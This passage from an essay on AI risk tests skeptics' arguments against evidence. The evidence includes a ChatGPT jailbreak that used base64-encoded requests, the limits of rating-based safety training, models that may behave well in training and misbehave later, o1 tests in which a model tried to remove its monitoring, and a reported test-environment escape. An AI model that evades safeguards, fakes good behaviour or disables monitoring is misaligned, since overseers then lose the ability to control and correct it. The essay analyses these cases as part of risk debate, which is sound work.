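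One good reply is that an attacker can tolerate failure better than a patient can. A hacker can have a model write a thousand programs, run them all and keep the one that works, because he can see at once whether an attempt has succeeded. An unreliable model may be enough for that. The reply is weaker for biology, where each attempt takes time and materials and a mistake can kill the person who makes it.

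Marcus could also say that he was allowing for being wrong. Someone who is 90% sure that the models are incompetent can still warn about the 10% chance that they aren't, and Marcus did tell Platformer that "AI WILL DEFINITELY improve", though he doubted that language models alone would be enough. That position is respectable, but it differs from his argument about mediocre AI. If a warning holds only when the models are better than the speaker believes, the speaker should say so, and Marcus didn't when he warned about terrorists in March 2023.

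Cyberattacks rose in 2026, but only after the models had become skilled at long technical tasks. The rise therefore supports his warning about crime more than his explanation for it. People who had expected rapid progress had a better reason to predict those attacks than he did.

### Very able and still uneven

In 2019, Mitchell played down AI risk more because she thought a machine couldn't be generally intelligent without common sense, values and social judgment than because she thought AI was weak. She suspected that even our supposedly irrational biases help make us general thinkers "rather than narrow savants".

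In June 2026, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, she credited newer AI systems with winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and helping people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology. But she also wrote that such systems "perform extremely well until, often unexpectedly, they don’t." For example, Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In 2025 all the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions.

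Today's models have great ability in many subjects but lack dependable common sense. If they count as generally intelligent, Mitchell's claim is wrong. She would probably say they don't, since she stresses that a language model has no body, no sense of self and no concern about the consequences of its actions. Her claim then survives, but it doesn't apply to the machines people have actually built. Those may be closer to her "narrow savants", which she never argued would be safe.

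Her account of uneven ability also weakens the skeptics' inference that AI poses little risk. She points out that in people, one skill often predicts others, but not in AI. A model that is good at advanced mathematics may still be unable to count kiwis, and by the same reasoning, one that can't count kiwis may still be able to break into a power station. A model's failure at an easy task is therefore weak evidence that it will fail at a hard one, yet the skeptics had inferred from silly mistakes that the machines were too limited to be dangerous.

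The skeptics' best answer is that a takeover would require success in many fields at once. A machine that plans brilliantly but has an absurd blind spot would probably get caught, and the more blind spots it had, the safer we would be. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine with such uneven abilities could take over by itself. It is less reassuring when people work with the machine, because a criminal with ordinary common sense can supply what the model lacks.

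Mitchell's 2018 warning about misplaced trust comes out of this well, because uneven ability makes a machine's weaknesses harder to guess.

### From weak systems to strong ones

People who fear superintelligence can use the skeptics' own evidence to argue against the conclusion that AI poses little risk. Alexander did so on Astral Codex Ten in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from giving offensive or dangerous answers, but users got around the safeguards almost immediately. For example, it would explain how to hotwire a car if the user wrote the request in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. Alexander concluded that the world's leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs. People at those companies had admitted to him that they had no better method ready for more powerful systems.

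The usual method relied on people rating a model's answers. Alexander reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had needed about 6,000 examples of bad answers to halve the failure rate of a story-writing model. If a chatbot started with one bad answer in 100 and every 6,000 examples halved that rate, it would give about one bad answer in 100,000 after 60,000 examples. With a billion uses a day, that would still mean nearly 10,000 bad answers daily. The rate would also be far too high for a system where one failure could be disastrous.

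In 2019 Marcus and Davis argued that a machine with real understanding could follow an instruction not to harm people. If they were right, ChatGPT misbehaved because it was stupid, and a smarter machine would do better. Alexander didn't rule this out, and he had heard rumours that more intelligent models were a little better behaved. But ChatGPT could already explain eloquently what it was supposed to do and why, and then do something else, as people often do.

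Greater intelligence could even make the ratings less useful. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that its techniques rely on people supervising the AI and so "will not scale to superintelligence". People can't mark down a flaw in a plan that is too complicated for them to follow. Alexander added that a clever machine might behave well during training and misbehave later, as a burglar waits until the police have gone. ChatGPT was too simple to do this, but in the o1 tests two years later the model sometimes tried to remove the monitoring, a small sign that such behavior was becoming possible.

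It is still uncertain whether what is true of weak systems will hold for strong ones. Companies may have released chatbots with poor safeguards because the stakes were low, and Alexander suspected that OpenAI wanted the public to find the faults for it. Early aeroplanes often crashed, and engineers learned from the crashes how to build safe ones. Whether AI follows the same path depends on whether control improves faster than ability. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, after several more years of safety work, which suggests that it hasn't so far.

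This argument is consistent with what the skeptics believed about neural networks. A safeguard that works on familiar requests but fails on a request in base 64 is brittle in the way they described. Brittleness may delay superintelligence, which would lower the 1% in the earlier calculation, and the skeptics who found brittleness reassuring counted only this effect. But if the people who eventually build superintelligence still rely on brittle safeguards, brittleness also raises the 10%. Raising that figure to 50% would triple the total risk, to about 0.6%. To cancel out that increase, brittleness would have to make superintelligence five times less likely.
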